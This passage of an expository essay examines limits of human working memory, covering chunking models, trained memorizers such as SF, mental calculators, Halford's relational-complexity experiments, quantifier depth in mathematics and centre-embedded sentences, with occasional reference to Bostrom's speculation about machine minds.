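They then added chunking clusters. When a pause follows a group of items, a chunking cluster becomes active and suppresses the clusters of those items. The items stop firing, which makes room for others, but they leave a slower trace in their connections that takes tens of seconds to fade. If the chunking cluster switches off within that time, its items start firing again.

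When the simulated network received six items at an even pace, it kept four and lost two. With a slightly longer gap after the third item, it formed two chunks of three, and only the two chunking clusters kept firing. Switching off the first chunking cluster brought back its three items, which took turns firing with the second chunking cluster, for a total of four active clusters. The network could recover the second chunk in the same way.

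Chunks can form larger chunks too. Suppose someone hears eight items with a short pause after each pair and a longer one after the fourth. The network arranges them like this:

```
              P                       Q
          /       \               /       \
         a         b             c         d
       /   \     /   \         /   \     /   \
      1     2   3     4       5     6   7     8
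```

At rest, she holds only P and Q. To reach the first item, she has to open P and then a, while keeping in mind everything she hasn't opened.

| Step | What she holds | Places used |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing open | P, Q | 2 |
| Open P | a, b, Q | 3 |
| Open a | 1, 2, b, Q | 4 |

Storing the eight items takes two places, but getting any of them back takes four. This is the source of the limit. Let the chunk sizes be c₁ at the top level, c₂ at the next, and so on down to the items themselves. Opening one branch leaves c − 1 others unopened at each level, plus the item that she wants at the bottom. The total must fit within the basic capacity:

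(c₁ − 1) + (c₂ − 1) + … + 1 ≤ C.

The tree contains M = c₁ × c₂ × … items. With C = 4, she can divide her places in several ways.

| Chunk sizes from the top down | Places needed | Items recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 |
| 3, then 2 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 6 |
| 2, then 2, then 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 8 |

Pairs all the way down are always the best choice. Zhong and colleagues prove this with the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but there is a shorter route. Any whole number c is at most 2^(c−1), as 3 is less than 4 and 4 is less than 8. Multiplying these bounds over all the levels shows that M can't exceed 2 raised to the sum of the (c − 1) terms, and that sum is at most C − 1. The largest number of items that she can recover is therefore

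M* = 2^(C−1).

Each additional unit of C adds another level of pairs and doubles M*. A capacity of five gives 16 items and six gives 32. For a mind with a capacity of twenty, the formula gives 524,288, though other limits would apply long before that. In the simulations, items arrive about half a second apart. At that rate, presenting 524,288 items would take more than two days, and the traces of the first ones would fade within minutes.

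The formula also assumes that she keeps every chunk until the end. If she could discard each pair after saying it aloud, the later pairs would need fewer places, and she might manage a larger tree.

### Neurons at film cuts and words in a row

Zhong and colleagues looked for signs of chunking clusters in recordings from epilepsy patients who had watched short films with a cut in the middle. Other researchers had found neurons that fire at such cuts in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. If these neurons act like chunking clusters, the neurons that represent the film should fall quiet when the cut-detecting neurons fire, then gradually recover. About 130 milliseconds after the cut-detecting neurons peaked, the average activity of the other recorded neurons dipped and then rose again.

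This is weak support. The researchers couldn't tell which neurons represented the film, so they averaged all those that didn't respond specifically to cuts. The recordings don't show that one group inhibited the other, and an abrupt change of scene might cause a dip for other reasons. The patients were also watching films, not holding a list of items in mind.

To estimate the limit, Zhong and colleagues reanalysed a 1950 experiment by Miller and Jennifer Selfridge, who had asked people to recall strings of words that resembled English to different degrees. The least English-like strings were random words. In others, each word fitted the one before it, or the three before it, and so on up to ordinary text. Zhong and colleagues estimated the longest string of each kind that people could recall perfectly. The estimate rose as the strings became more like English, and levelled off at about eight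 words once each word fitted the previous three. Versions of the experiment in Danish and Hindi gave similar results.

For a capacity of four, the formula predicts a limit of eight words for perfect average recall, but nobody in the original experiment achieved perfect average recall, even on the shortest strings. The figure of eight comes from extending straight lines beyond the data, and the capacity of four comes from other studies. It's also unclear whether a word is the right unit. "Oh my God" is three words but probably one item for an English speaker, so ordinary text should sometimes allow more than eight words.

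A better test would compare individuals. Cowan reports capacities from two to six, so the formula gives limits from 2 to 32 items. If people with a capacity of six can't recall far more well-grouped items than people with a capacity of four, the formula is wrong or something else limits them first. Zhong and colleagues say that researchers still need to show more directly that people form chunks of chunks in working memory. Their model also doesn't explain how the brain decides when to close or reopen a chunk, and relies on outside signals for both.

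### When a chunk has to be opened

Chunking relies on learned patterns or cues in the input. Smith needed long practice with his octal names, chess masters need familiar patterns, and the simulated network needs a pause to mark where one group ends. Someone who hears random digits at an even pace and knows no code for them has to group them herself as they arrive.

A chunk also saves room only while a person doesn't need to work with its parts. When multiplying 48 by 19, she can keep 480 in mind as one number while she works out 8 × 9. But when she adds 432 to it, she has to handle the hundreds, tens and units separately, so the single item becomes three again.

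The tree of eight items shows how restrictive this can be. She can recall all eight in turn with four places. But to compare the first item with the last, she has to open both sides of the tree and hold 1, 2, b, c, 7 and 8. That takes six places, so she can make the comparison only by dropping some of the others. Chunking has doubled the number of items she can recall, but she still can't bring more than four together at once.

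## What do exceptional memorizers and mental calculators show?

In May 1978, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, known as SF, began practising the memory-span task. On the first day he could repeat back seven digits, like most people. After 264 sessions over two years, his best score was 82. This was more than ten times most people's span, and practice seemed to have enlarged his working memory by as much.

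### How SF remembered 82 digits

SF was Steve Faloon. K. Anders Ericsson, who ran the experiment with William Chase, recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that SF was about as typical a student as they could have hoped to find. An experimenter read out one digit per second, and SF repeated the list in order. If he got it right, the next list was one digit longer. If not, it was one digit shorter. After each list he described what he had been thinking.

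Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, report that their subject rehearsed the digits for four days, reached eight or nine, and said he could go no further. On the fifth day he got past ten. He was a good long-distance runner and had started to hear the digits as running times. The group 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Groups that could not be times became ages, so 896 was an "eighty-nine point six years old, very old man". Chase and Ericsson checked his description by changing the lists. His span, which averaged 16 digits at that stage, fell by about 20% when none of the groups could be a running time and rose by more than 25% when all of them could.

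Coding digits as running times would not alone have been enough for SF to keep improving. Another participant coded digits as dates, so 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. She improved as fast as SF at first, but stalled at about 18 digits, or four groups, and quit after about 100 hours of practice. Chase and Ericsson think she was keeping a reminder of each group in short-term memory, which had room for only four.

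Before hearing each list, SF decided how to divide it into groups of three or four digits, the groups into larger groups, and those into larger ones again. Chase and Ericsson call this plan a retrieval structure, a set of places in long-term memory that a person can revisit in order. SF linked each running time to its place as he heard it. To recall the digits, he thought of each place, which reminded him of the running time and then the exact digits.

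This tree looks like the chunks of chunks in Zhong and colleagues' model, but SF didn't need working memory to hold the branches he hadn't reached yet. He could recall 22 groups, while their formula gives a limit of eight for a working memory capacity of four.

Several experiments support the view that SF held most of the list in long-term memory. When he had to recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before recalling a list, he forgot only the last group. When the experimenters stopped him in the middle of a list, he had in mind the last few digits, the group before them, and what that group meant to him. After an hour of lists, he could recall about 80% of the groups from the whole session.

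His working memory seems to have stayed the same size. His groups almost never exceeded four digits, he never combined more than three or four groups at a time, and his span for consonants did not increase. Chase and Ericsson concluded that short-term memory reliably holds three or four units, however much a person practises. Cowan reached a similar figure two decades later by other methods.

The evidence comes from very few people. Chase and Ericsson trained a second runner, DD, in SF's system, and he reached 68 digits after 286 sessions. Neither man practised much with letters, so the consonant result doesn't show that the skill can't transfer. SF once used his retrieval structure to remember 14 names perfectly. But if practice had enlarged his working memory, he should have remembered more consonants without special training.

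### Long-term working memory

In 1995, Ericsson and Walter Kintsch extended this explanation to experts in general and called it long-term working memory. According to Delaney (2018), in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory*, an expert learns to pick out the information she will need, quickly connects it to things she already knows, and later recreates the same cues to retrieve it. Psychologists had thought long-term memory was too slow and unreliable for this, partly because their experiments used unrelated items. In one experiment, people forgot half of a list of word pairs within 48 seconds.

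A waiter whom Ericsson studied with Peter Polson could take up to 17 dinner orders without writing them down. He sorted each order by category as he heard it, then looked for a pattern within each category. For example, he remembered the salad dressings blue cheese, oil and vinegar, oil and vinegar, and Thousand Island by their initials, as "boot". He found the task much harder when the experimenters combined dishes at random than in the restaurant, where only a few of the possible combinations are common.

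Most adults have a similar skill with language. In an experiment that Chase and Ericsson describe, people could repeat sentences of about 14 words half the time, but only six or seven of the same words in scrambled order. Later, without warning, the experimenters gave people one word from each sequence as a cue. People recalled at least some of the rest for 79% of the sentences and 12% of the scrambled lists.

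A trained memory skill has to suit the task it is used for. Delaney cites a woman with no chess experience who learned in 50 hours to memorise chess positions. She could put the pieces back on the board, but what she had stored did not help her play. The memorist Rajan, who had trained on digits, reached a span of 26 for symbols such as @ and # after eight sessions, but he first had to practise turning each symbol into a digit. Hambrick (1998), summarising Ericsson and Kintsch, writes that people acquire long-term working memory in particular domains and that it is not a "generalizable capacity".

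Delaney notes that Ericsson and Kintsch's theory is a verbal framework whose predictions are sometimes vague. According to its main rival, template theory, experts store large patterns with some parts left blank, and quickly fill in the blanks for the case in front of them. A chess player might know an arrangement of a dozen pieces, with the contents of several other squares left unspecified. In both theories, the extra information is in long-term memory. They differ on how experts store so much so fast, and it may take computer models of both to decide between them.

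After about 100 hours of practice, SF still needed an average of 6.4 seconds to recall a group of digits when given its position in the list. Chase and Ericsson speculate that with enough skill, recall would take less than a second, about as long as recall from short-term memory.

### Memory athletes

Competitors at the World Memory Championships mostly use the method of loci, in which a person imagines each item at a point along a familiar route and later mentally retraces the route to recall the items. According to *Delaying memory decline* (2020), Alexander Mullen memorised the order of a pack of cards in 19.4 seconds, and Johannes Mallow memorised 504 digits in five minutes. In *Neural evidence for the use of digit-image mnemonic in a superior memorist* (2015), Yin, Lou and colleagues studied a man who had recited 67,890 digits of pi. He had an image for every pair of digits from 00 to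 99 and linked the images into stories.

*Routes to remembering* (Maguire, Valentine and colleagues, 2002) compared ten such memorizers with ten other men. Eight of the memorizers had placed at the highest levels in the championships. They had practised for 11 years on average.

| Test | Memorizers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated verbal IQ | 111 | 112 |
| Reasoning with patterns (population average 10) | 12.9 | 12.4 |
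| Three-digit numbers recognised, out of 30 | 25.9 | 18.5 |
| Faces recognised, out of 30 | 27.6 | 25.7 |
| Snowflakes recognised, out of 30 | 19.7 | 19.7 |

The memorizers did much better than the other men at remembering numbers, which they had practised turning into people, animals and objects, but no better at remembering snowflakes, which are hard to put into words and which they did not normally practise. A generally larger memory should have helped with both. Nine of the ten memorizers used the method of loci for at least some of the tasks, and as a group they showed more activity than the other men in brain regions that people use to find their way.

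Maguire and colleagues found no difference in brain structure, but ten people are too few to rule one out. *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance* later compared 23 leading memory athletes with matched controls and found that the athletes had a larger hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. Training might have enlarged it, or people who already had a larger one might be more likely to succeed at the sport.

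A training experiment avoids this problem. Dresler, Shirer and colleagues (2017), in *Mnemonic training reshapes brain networks to support superior memory*, recruited people with no experience of memory techniques for a six-week study. There were 51 participants in three groups, according to Discover's *You Can Become a Memory Champion, Too*. Those who learned the method of loci went from recalling 26 words on a 72-word list to recalling 62, and still did better than before some months later. A second group practised a working-memory task, which Smithsonian Magazine compares to the card game Concentration, and gained about 11 words. The third group did no training and hardly improved.

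Six weeks of training in the method of loci therefore helped far more than the same amount of practice at holding items in mind. But the test used an ordered list of words, which is the kind of material people use the method for. Gains on other material tend to be smaller. In *Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory*, children spent 22 days learning to turn digits into images. Their short-term memory improved, but the improvement carried over only to a limited extent.

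### How calculators avoid the limit

Mental calculators are a better test than memory athletes of whether stored information can do the job of working memory, because they have to compute with what they store, while memory athletes only have to recall it.

Chase and Ericsson studied Arthur Benjamin, a 20-year-old who performed mental arithmetic on stage. He could square a four-digit number in about 30 seconds, using the identity

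A² = (A + d)(A − d) + d².

He chose d so that one of the two factors was a single digit followed by zeros. To square 3,456, he would take d = 456 and then apply the same trick to 456:

3,456² = 3,000 × 3,912 + 456²  
456² = 500 × 412 + 44²  
3,456² = 11,736,000 + 206,000 + 1,936 = 11,943,936

He knew 44² by heart, so the problem required only two easy multiplications and some addition. But he still had to remember 11,736,000 while he worked on 456². He used a code that turned digits into consonants, so 736 became "key mug". He also stored one digit on his fingers.

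Chase and Ericsson used the mental calculator's descriptions to build a step-by-step model of his procedure, then counted how many steps back each number he used came from. More than half came from the step immediately before. The numbers he had turned into words were the ones he needed again much later. Although he had arranged the work so that he seldom needed many numbers at once, his error rate still rose from about 7% for two-digit numbers to about 45% for five-digit ones.

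Alexander Aitken, a professor of mathematics at Edinburgh, found the same squaring method at about the same age as Benjamin, around 12. He could also instantly name the factors of any number up to 1,500. He recognized 1,147, for example, as 31 × 37, a single familiar object that took up less working memory than four separate digits and had factors he could use to simplify a calculation.

Rüdiger Gamm, a German calculator, was bad at arithmetic at school. At about 20 he came across a method for finding the weekday of any date, and he later trained for up to four hours a day for a television contest. He memorised tables of squares, cubes and roots, and many shortcuts. A product such as 68 × 76 took him seven steps and about five seconds. Pesenti, Seron and colleagues (1999), in *Basic and Exceptional Calculation Abilities in a Calculating Prodigy*, attribute his skill to long-term memory, knowledge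 of procedures and good short-term memory. He could repeat 11 digits, compared with seven for the control participants, but his span for letters was normal.

In 2001, Pesenti's group used positron emission tomography, which tracks brain activity, to scan Gamm and six other people while they calculated. Many of the same regions were active in all seven, but Gamm also used several regions that earlier studies had linked to memory for particular events. The researchers concluded that he was storing intermediate results in long-term memory, as Ericsson and Kintsch's theory would predict. This evidence is indirect, since a brain region can serve more than one purpose, and Gamm was the only expert in the study.

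Zacharias Dase, who performed across German-speaking Europe in the 1840s, may have been the most extreme mental calculator. By contemporary accounts, he multiplied two eight-digit numbers in his head in 54 seconds, and two 100-digit numbers in eight and three-quarter hours. The longer problem takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications by the school method, so he averaged one about every three seconds. That requires exceptional memory and stamina, but each step is no more complicated than in the shorter problem.

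Dase also calculated pi to 200 decimal places in about two months, using a formula that the mathematician Schulz von Strassnitzky gave him. Dase was ideal for making tables of prime factors, and Carl Friedrich Gauss supported that work. Gauss valued him as a calculator, not as a mathematician, and others reportedly tried and failed to teach him elementary mathematics.

### Shereshevsky's trouble with abstraction

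Solomon Shereshevsky worked for a Moscow newspaper in the 1920s. His editor noticed that he never took notes and sent him to be tested, and the psychologist Alexander Luria studied him for nearly 30 years. In *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968), Luria reports that Shereshevsky could repeat long lists forwards and backwards, sometimes many years after hearing them. Sounds had colours and textures for him. He often memorized a list by picturing its items along a familiar street, much as memory athletes do.

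According to Luria, Shereshevsky's mental images interfered with his understanding. Poetry confused him because every word produced its own picture, and he struggled with ideas such as "nothing" and "infinity" because he couldn't picture them. He memorised a table of digits whose rows ran 1234, 2345, 3456 and so on just as he would any other table, without noticing the rule.

Shereshevsky's difficulties don't establish that a mind which remembers everything can't generalise, though writers often cite them as evidence for this. They often compare him to Funes, the character in a 1942 story by Jorge Luis Borges who remembers every leaf on every tree and can hardly think. Luria's book is partly a work of literature too. He wanted to portray a whole person, and he relied heavily on Shereshevsky's descriptions of his own mind. He did not give the same poems and tables to a comparison group, so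 it's hard to say how unusual the difficulties were. With only one case, we also can't separate the effects of a vast memory from those of unusually vivid imagery, or of years spent memorising nonsense for audiences.

Other memorizers give reason to doubt the general lesson. Chase and Ericsson gave SF a table of 50 digits that Luria had used with Shereshevsky. After another year of practice, SF learned it substantially faster than Shereshevsky had. Once untrained people had learned the table properly, they could recite its rows, columns and diagonals almost as quickly as the experts. Maguire and colleagues found that the memorizers they tested reasoned as well as the men they were compared with, so a trained memory doesn't seem to damage abstract thought, whatever happened in Shereshevsky's case.

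### Does memory without insight show that capacity doesn't matter?

Dase and Shereshevsky remembered far more than other people and apparently understood less. Their cases can look like evidence against Bostrom's idea that a machine with more working memory would have deeper thoughts.

Bostrom's claim, though, is about how many items a mind can relate at once, and neither man is known to have been exceptional at that. SF had stored 22 groups of digits but had to retrieve them. When the experimenters named one group and asked for its neighbour, he took 4.4 seconds, or 10.1 if the two belonged to different larger groups. Benjamin also retrieved his partial products one at a time. None of these people could look at 20 new and unrelated items and see how they fit together, so we can't learn from their lives what such a person would think, and their lives don't support Bostrom's claim either.

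Chase and Ericsson, however, argue that retrieval structures should count as part of working memory, because they give direct and fairly fast access to information that a person can then use in thinking. If so, it seems that people can expand their working memory for a familiar kind of task with a few hundred hours of practice, and a mind built with more room would have less of an advantage there. People can prepare this way only when they know what kind of information to expect. SF knew that he would hear digits, and the waiter knew that every diner would choose a dressing. Someone facing a new kind of problem doesn't yet know which facts belong together, so she can't prepare places for them.

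The way these people came to be noticed is also a problem. Suppose that one person in a thousand has an exceptional memory, one in a thousand has exceptional insight, and the two are unrelated. A million people will then include about 1,000 with each gift and one with both. If biographers write only about people with at least one of the gifts, everyone in their books with an ordinary memory will have exceptional insight, compared with one in a thousand of those with an exceptional memory. Readers will wrongly conclude that an exceptional memory prevents insight.

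Calculators with no other talent were also more likely to perform on stage, which led people to write about them. Most calculators were well-educated professionals, among them the engineer George Bidder and the mathematics professor Gottfried Rückle, and Chase and Ericsson reject the common belief that most were intellectually disabled. Gauss was a calculating prodigy as a boy, and Aitken did important work on matrices and statistics. John von Neumann, who helped to found game theory and modern computing, was famous among his colleagues for calculating in his head, and Herman Goldstine recalled that he could recite books word for word years after reading them.

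These examples are also a biased sample, because people collect stories about the memories of famous mathematicians, not obscure ones. They do show that one person can have both gifts, but it is less clear whether one helped the other. Aitken's knowledge of factors saved him steps in a calculation, but it would have been little use in proving a theorem about matrices.

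## How many variables can people relate at once, and how far can they stack abstractions?

Bostrom's claim is about the ability to see how a large number of separate things depend on one another, which memorising a long list doesn't require. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) argue in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* that psychologists should define capacity by this ability rather than by the number of items a person can hold in memory. Their measure is relational complexity, the number of variables a person must relate in a single step.

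They illustrate it with a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller. If Friday comes five days after the day before yesterday, what day is tomorrow? The puzzle is surprisingly hard, even though there is little to remember and everyone knows the days of the week. The day before yesterday was two days ago, so five days after it is three days from now. If that day is Friday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. The difficulty is finding where to start, because no part of the question identifies a day until the reader relates it to the other parts.

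### From one variable to four

A variable in this sense is a place in a relation that different things can fill.

| Relation | Variables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | 1 | Fido is a dog; John is happy |
| Binary | 2 | A horse is bigger than a mouse |
| Ternary | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5; a love triangle |
| Quaternary | 4 | 1/2 = 3/6, or any other proportion |

If a woman's choice of restaurant depends only on how much money she has, she is relating two variables. If she also spends more on important occasions, but mainly when she has plenty of money, she is relating three. If hunger makes her spend more too, unless she is really poor, she is relating four.

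A task is as complex as its hardest step when people use the easiest method available to them. Counting a box of peas takes many steps, but none of them is complex. People can therefore manage a complicated task by splitting it into simpler steps, which Halford and colleagues call segmentation. In an experiment by Glenda Andrews and Halford, young children found it easier to build a tower from instructions such as "red above green" and "green above blue" than to say in advance whether red would be above blue. They could build the tower by following one instruction at a time, but to predict the order they had to combine two.

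Someone has to plan the steps first, though, which requires some understanding of how the parts of the problem fit together. People can follow a teacher's method for a problem they could not have broken into steps themselves.

People can also join several variables into one, which Halford and colleagues call conceptual chunking. Velocity is distance divided by time, a relation between three variables, but a driver reads it as a single number on a dial. To work out how her velocity changes when she covers twice the distance in half the time, she has to go back to all three variables.

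Some relations among three variables can't be split into relations between pairs without losing information. Suppose John plays tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark plays soccer at the park. Remembering who plays which game and where people play each game is enough to reconstruct these facts. Now suppose Mark starts playing soccer at the school as well. It is true that John plays soccer, that people play soccer at the school, and that John plays at the school, but combining these facts wrongly suggests that John plays soccer at the school. Person, game and place therefore have to be remembered together.

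### Why four?

Halford and colleagues put the human limit at about one quaternary relation (a relation among four variables) at a time. They argue for this partly by analogy. People hold about four chunks, and a variable is an independent unit of information much like a chunk, so people should be able to relate about four variables. This doesn't follow automatically, since someone might hold four things and be able to relate only two of them. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007) develop the idea in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, where they propose that working memory is limited in the items people keep active, reasoning is limited in the relations between those items, and the two limits are related.

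The 1998 paper also reports a survey in which researchers asked 30 academics and graduate students which statistical interactions they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way interactions at most, fourteen said three-way, and six said four-way. A three-way interaction relates three causes and one outcome, so the most common answer fits a limit of four variables. But nobody checked whether the respondents could interpret these interactions correctly.

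Halford and colleagues use simulated neural networks to suggest a reason for the limit. Their network needs a unit for every combination of the features of a relation's name and of its terms. If ten numbers describe the name and ten describe each term, a relation between two variables takes 10³ units, one between four takes 10⁵, and one between five takes 10⁶. A network could use fewer units by linking each term to its role separately, but after storing that John loves Mary and Tom loves Wendy, it would have two lovers and two loved ones, with no record of who loves whom. Numbering the facts solves this, but the network would then sometimes have to search through all of them to find the right one. The rapid growth in units therefore comes from one way of encoding relations, and a machine that could search quickly might encode them differently.

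### Thirty academics and a graph of cakes

Halford, Baker and colleagues tested the limit directly in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked people to interpret statistical interactions in bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics such as cakes. In an interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another. The ratings below are made up to show how interactions build on one another.

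| Cake | Rating when fresh | Rating when frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chocolate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain carrot | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Iced chocolate | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Iced carrot | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Among plain cakes, the preference for fresh ones rises from 1 for chocolate to 3 for carrot. That rise of 2 is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. Among iced cakes, the rise is 5. The difference of 3 between the two rises is a three-way interaction. Adding a fourth variable, such as the size of the cake, would require a second table like this one and a comparison of the two. Each further variable doubles the number of bars, so a four-way interaction takes 16 bars and a five-way one 32.

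The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with such data. For each graph, they chose the wording that made a verbal description correct. The researchers tried to keep everything except complexity equal. For example, they compared one four-way interaction with two three-way interactions, which together have as many bars and about as much text.

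People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they did no better than chance with five-way interactions. Their confidence also fell, according to a University of Queensland news release (2005). The researchers concluded that four variables are about the limit.

Thirty people is a small sample, and these participants were better prepared than most people would be. Their preparation makes their failure on five-way interactions more striking, but it also means we can't infer the average person's limit from this experiment. We also can't infer how far someone would get with as much practice as SF had, because the participants were experienced in ordinary data analysis but hadn't spent hundreds of hours on five-way interactions.

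The number four also depends on what counts as a variable. By the rule in the 1998 paper, a four-way interaction relates five variables, because the rating is also a variable. The wording of the task may explain the difference, since it encouraged people to treat the preference for fresh cakes as a single thing, which merges the rating with the first variable.

### Relating variables together or one pair at a time

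A later experiment casts doubt on whether people take in even four values together. In *Reading a Graph Is Like Reading a Paragraph*, Boger and Franconeri (2024) showed people simple bar graphs, each containing an improbable fact, for 15 seconds. They placed the two bars that revealed the fact either side by side or further apart, then asked people whether they had noticed it.

| Improbable fact in a graph with four bars | Missed it, bars apart | Missed it, bars together |
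|---|---|---|
| A phone battery lasts longer on video calls than on audio calls | 58% | 32% |
| A burger with fries has fewer calories than the burger alone | 54% | 24% |
| A child shrinks between the ages of 10 and 12 | 44% | 0% |

Boger and Franconeri suggest that people may be able to judge only one relation between bars at a time. Their participants didn't know which comparison mattered, so these figures show what people overlook rather than what they can't combine. But if people do compare bars one pair at a time, the academics in the earlier study must have worked through their graphs in steps, remembering each result. Their failure on five-way interactions would then show how many comparisons they could make in sequence before losing track, rather than how many variables they could relate at once.

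Other tasks with four terms are easy. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, asked 220 students to put letters in order from clues such as B < G, G > K and B < K. The students averaged 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four. They had unlimited time and could place one letter at a time, so they probably never had to relate all four at once.

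Halford's theory allows for this, which makes it hard to refute. Whenever people succeed with many variables, a defender can reply that they must have split the task or combined some of the variables. The graph experiment is valuable because its designers tried to prevent splitting, but the theory needs more tests like it. According to *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience*, relational complexity is not the only source of mental load, because people may also have to keep unrelated information in mind for later steps.

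Even a five-way interaction can be broken down with pencil and paper. It is the difference between two four-way interactions, each of which is the difference between two three-way ones, and so on down to pairs of bars. The academics could have worked out the answer this way, so the experiment is about as close as psychology comes to testing Bostrom's remark that people handle some relationships only by "plodding calculation". It supports the remark for one kind of relationship, but nobody knows whether a mind with more working memory would see a five-way interaction at a glance or just do the subtractions without paper.

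### "For every" and "there is"

Mathematicians meet a related limit in statements that alternate between the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". Neighbouring quantifiers of the same type count as one group, and the number of groups is the statement's quantifier depth.

| Depth | Statement | Quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No square is negative | for every x |
| 2 | Every number has a larger one | for every x there is a y |
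| 3 | f is continuous at x | for every ε there is a δ such that for every y |
| 4 | f is continuous somewhere | there is an x such that for every ε there is a δ such that for every y |

A function f turns one number into another, as squaring turns 3 into 9. Roughly, f is continuous at x if small enough changes to x make only small changes to the result. In the exact definition, for every positive tolerance ε there must be a positive distance δ such that f(y) is within ε of f(x) whenever y is within δ of x.

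To convince herself that this is true, a student needs a rule for choosing δ from ε, and she has to check that the rule works for every y. If the statement continued with another "there is", she would need a second rule, whose choice could depend on both ε and y. Each new "there is" adds a rule that can depend on more of the earlier variables.

The order of the variables matters as much as the number of groups. A function is continuous everywhere if for every x and ε there is a δ such that for every y the condition holds. It is uniformly continuous if for every ε there is a δ such that for every x and y the condition holds. Both definitions have depth three and use the same four variables, but δ can depend on x in the first, while moving x after δ in the second means that the same δ has to work for every x.

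Squaring is continuous everywhere but not uniformly continuous. With a tolerance of 1, the distance δ can be nearly 0.05 at x = 10, but only about 0.0005 at x = 1,000. Any fixed δ, however small, fails for large enough x. The definitions of continuity and uniform continuity have the same relational complexity and the same quantifier depth, and the difference between them is easy to miss.

The logician Hartley Rogers remarked in his 1967 textbook on recursive functions that the mind seems limited to four or five alternations of quantifiers (switches between "for all" and "there exists"). He suggested that much of the machinery of mathematics, including its central lemmas, exists to help people handle one or two more. Richard Schroeppel guessed that routine mathematics might reach a depth of about eight, in a mailing-list post that Baker (2006) replies to in *quantifier depth*. The linguist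 Geoffrey Pullum put the limit lower for everyday language, writing in a 2011 remark quoted in the forum post *Tidbit* that people have major difficulties with nested negations and quantifiers beyond a depth of one or two. For example, most readers take "no head injury is too trivial to ignore" as advice to see a doctor, though it literally means that even the most trivial injury can be ignored.

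These observations come from people who know the material well, not from experiments. The depth people can manage also varies from case to case, as chess problems show. "White can force mate in three" has depth five: there is a move such that for every reply there is a move such that for every reply there is a move that gives mate. Strong players can see much longer forced wins, often because each check leaves the opponent only one or two replies.

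A shallow statement can be very hard too. Hilbert's tenth problem is to find a procedure that can tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Baker points out that the problem uses only "there is". Mathematicians have proved that no such procedure exists.

### How concepts hide quantifiers

Schroeppel counts five groups in the theorem that the sum of two continuous functions is continuous: for every f and g there is a sum h such that for every x and ε there is a δ such that for every y the condition holds. Writing f + g instead of h removes the first "there is" and reduces the count to three. Schroeppel also takes the continuity of f and g for granted. Spelling it out would bring in three more groups for each function.

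The word "continuous" already stands for those quantifiers. Topology, the study of shapes and spaces, shortens the definition itself. It calls a set open if every point in it has some room around it that is also in the set. A function is then continuous if, for every open set of results, the inputs that give results in that set also form an open set. This definition has one visible "for every" because the alternating quantifiers are now inside the definition of "open".

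The axiom of choice, a basic assumption of set theory, works the same way. *Quantifier complexity in set theory* (2003) quotes a message in which Marcin Mostowski gave a version with more than six quantifiers and a depth of four. In ordinary words, the axiom is that, given any collection of non-empty boxes, you can choose one thing from each. Most people can follow that, because the word "choose" replaces several quantifiers.

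Joining variables and packing away quantifiers both raise abstraction height. Halford and colleagues give an example from physics.

| Concept | Definition | Variables to relate |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | distance / time | 3 |
| Acceleration | (later velocity − earlier velocity) / time | 4 |
| Force | mass × acceleration | 3 |

Force depends on a mass, two distances and three times when velocity and acceleration are written out in full. Counting force itself, that makes seven variables, well beyond the limit in the graph experiment. A physics student handles all seven without relating more than four at once. If every new concept combined three separate ones from the layer below, ten layers would cover 3¹⁰, or 59,049, basic variables.

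### What the height of a library says about one mind

The long chains of definitions in formal libraries are a poor guide to how many layers any one person has in her head. Their length depends partly on style, since splitting a long definition into a chain of three adds two layers but no new ideas. Many people also build these libraries together, and someone who uses a theorem needs to know only its statement, so she may not know the lowest layers at all. MathLib constructs the real numbers from sequences of fractions, but engineers use real numbers all their lives without having seen that construction.

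The number of layers a person has to unpack at once would be a more informative measure than the length of a chain of definitions. A mathematician checking a proof about continuous functions may have to unpack "continuous" to find a particular δ, which means relating ε, δ, x and y again. If she also has to unpack another concept at the same time, the variables of both have to fit in the same limited working memory. Studies of experts at work could measure how many layers they unpack at once.

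Stacking also works only when a good intermediate concept exists. Velocity is useful because acceleration depends on distance and time only through velocity, so we can forget the original numbers without losing anything. Finding such a concept can make even a five-way interaction easy to understand. For example, suppose a light has five switches, and flipping any one of them changes whether the light is on. Someone who knows the positions of only four switches can't tell whether it is on, so all five have to be considered together. But someone who notices that the light is on whenever an odd number of switches are up can count the switches that are up.

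If coin tosses had determined whether the light was on for each of the 32 combinations, there would probably be no such idea to find. A person would have to look up each combination in a table. A mind with enough working memory could hold the whole table at once, but it is not clear that it would understand the light any better than the person did.

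## How deeply can people nest clauses in a sentence?

Sentences are useful for studying nesting depth because a writer can add unfinished levels one at a time by placing one clause in the middle of another. Linguists call this centre-embedding.

| Levels | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rat fled. |
| 1 | The rat the cat chased fled. |
| 2 | The rat the cat the dog bit chased fled. |
| 3 | The rat the cat the dog the boy owned bit chased fled. |

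All four follow the rules of English grammar, but most people get lost at two levels. In the longest sentence, the reader has to keep track of these nouns:

| After reading | Nouns still waiting for their verbs |
|---|---|
| the rat | rat |
| the cat | rat, cat |
| the dog | rat, cat, dog |
| the boy | rat, cat, dog, boy |
| owned | rat, cat, dog |
| bit | rat, cat |
| chased | rat |
| fled | none |

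The verbs arrive in the reverse order of the nouns, so the reader has to match each one to the most recent noun that doesn't have a verb yet.

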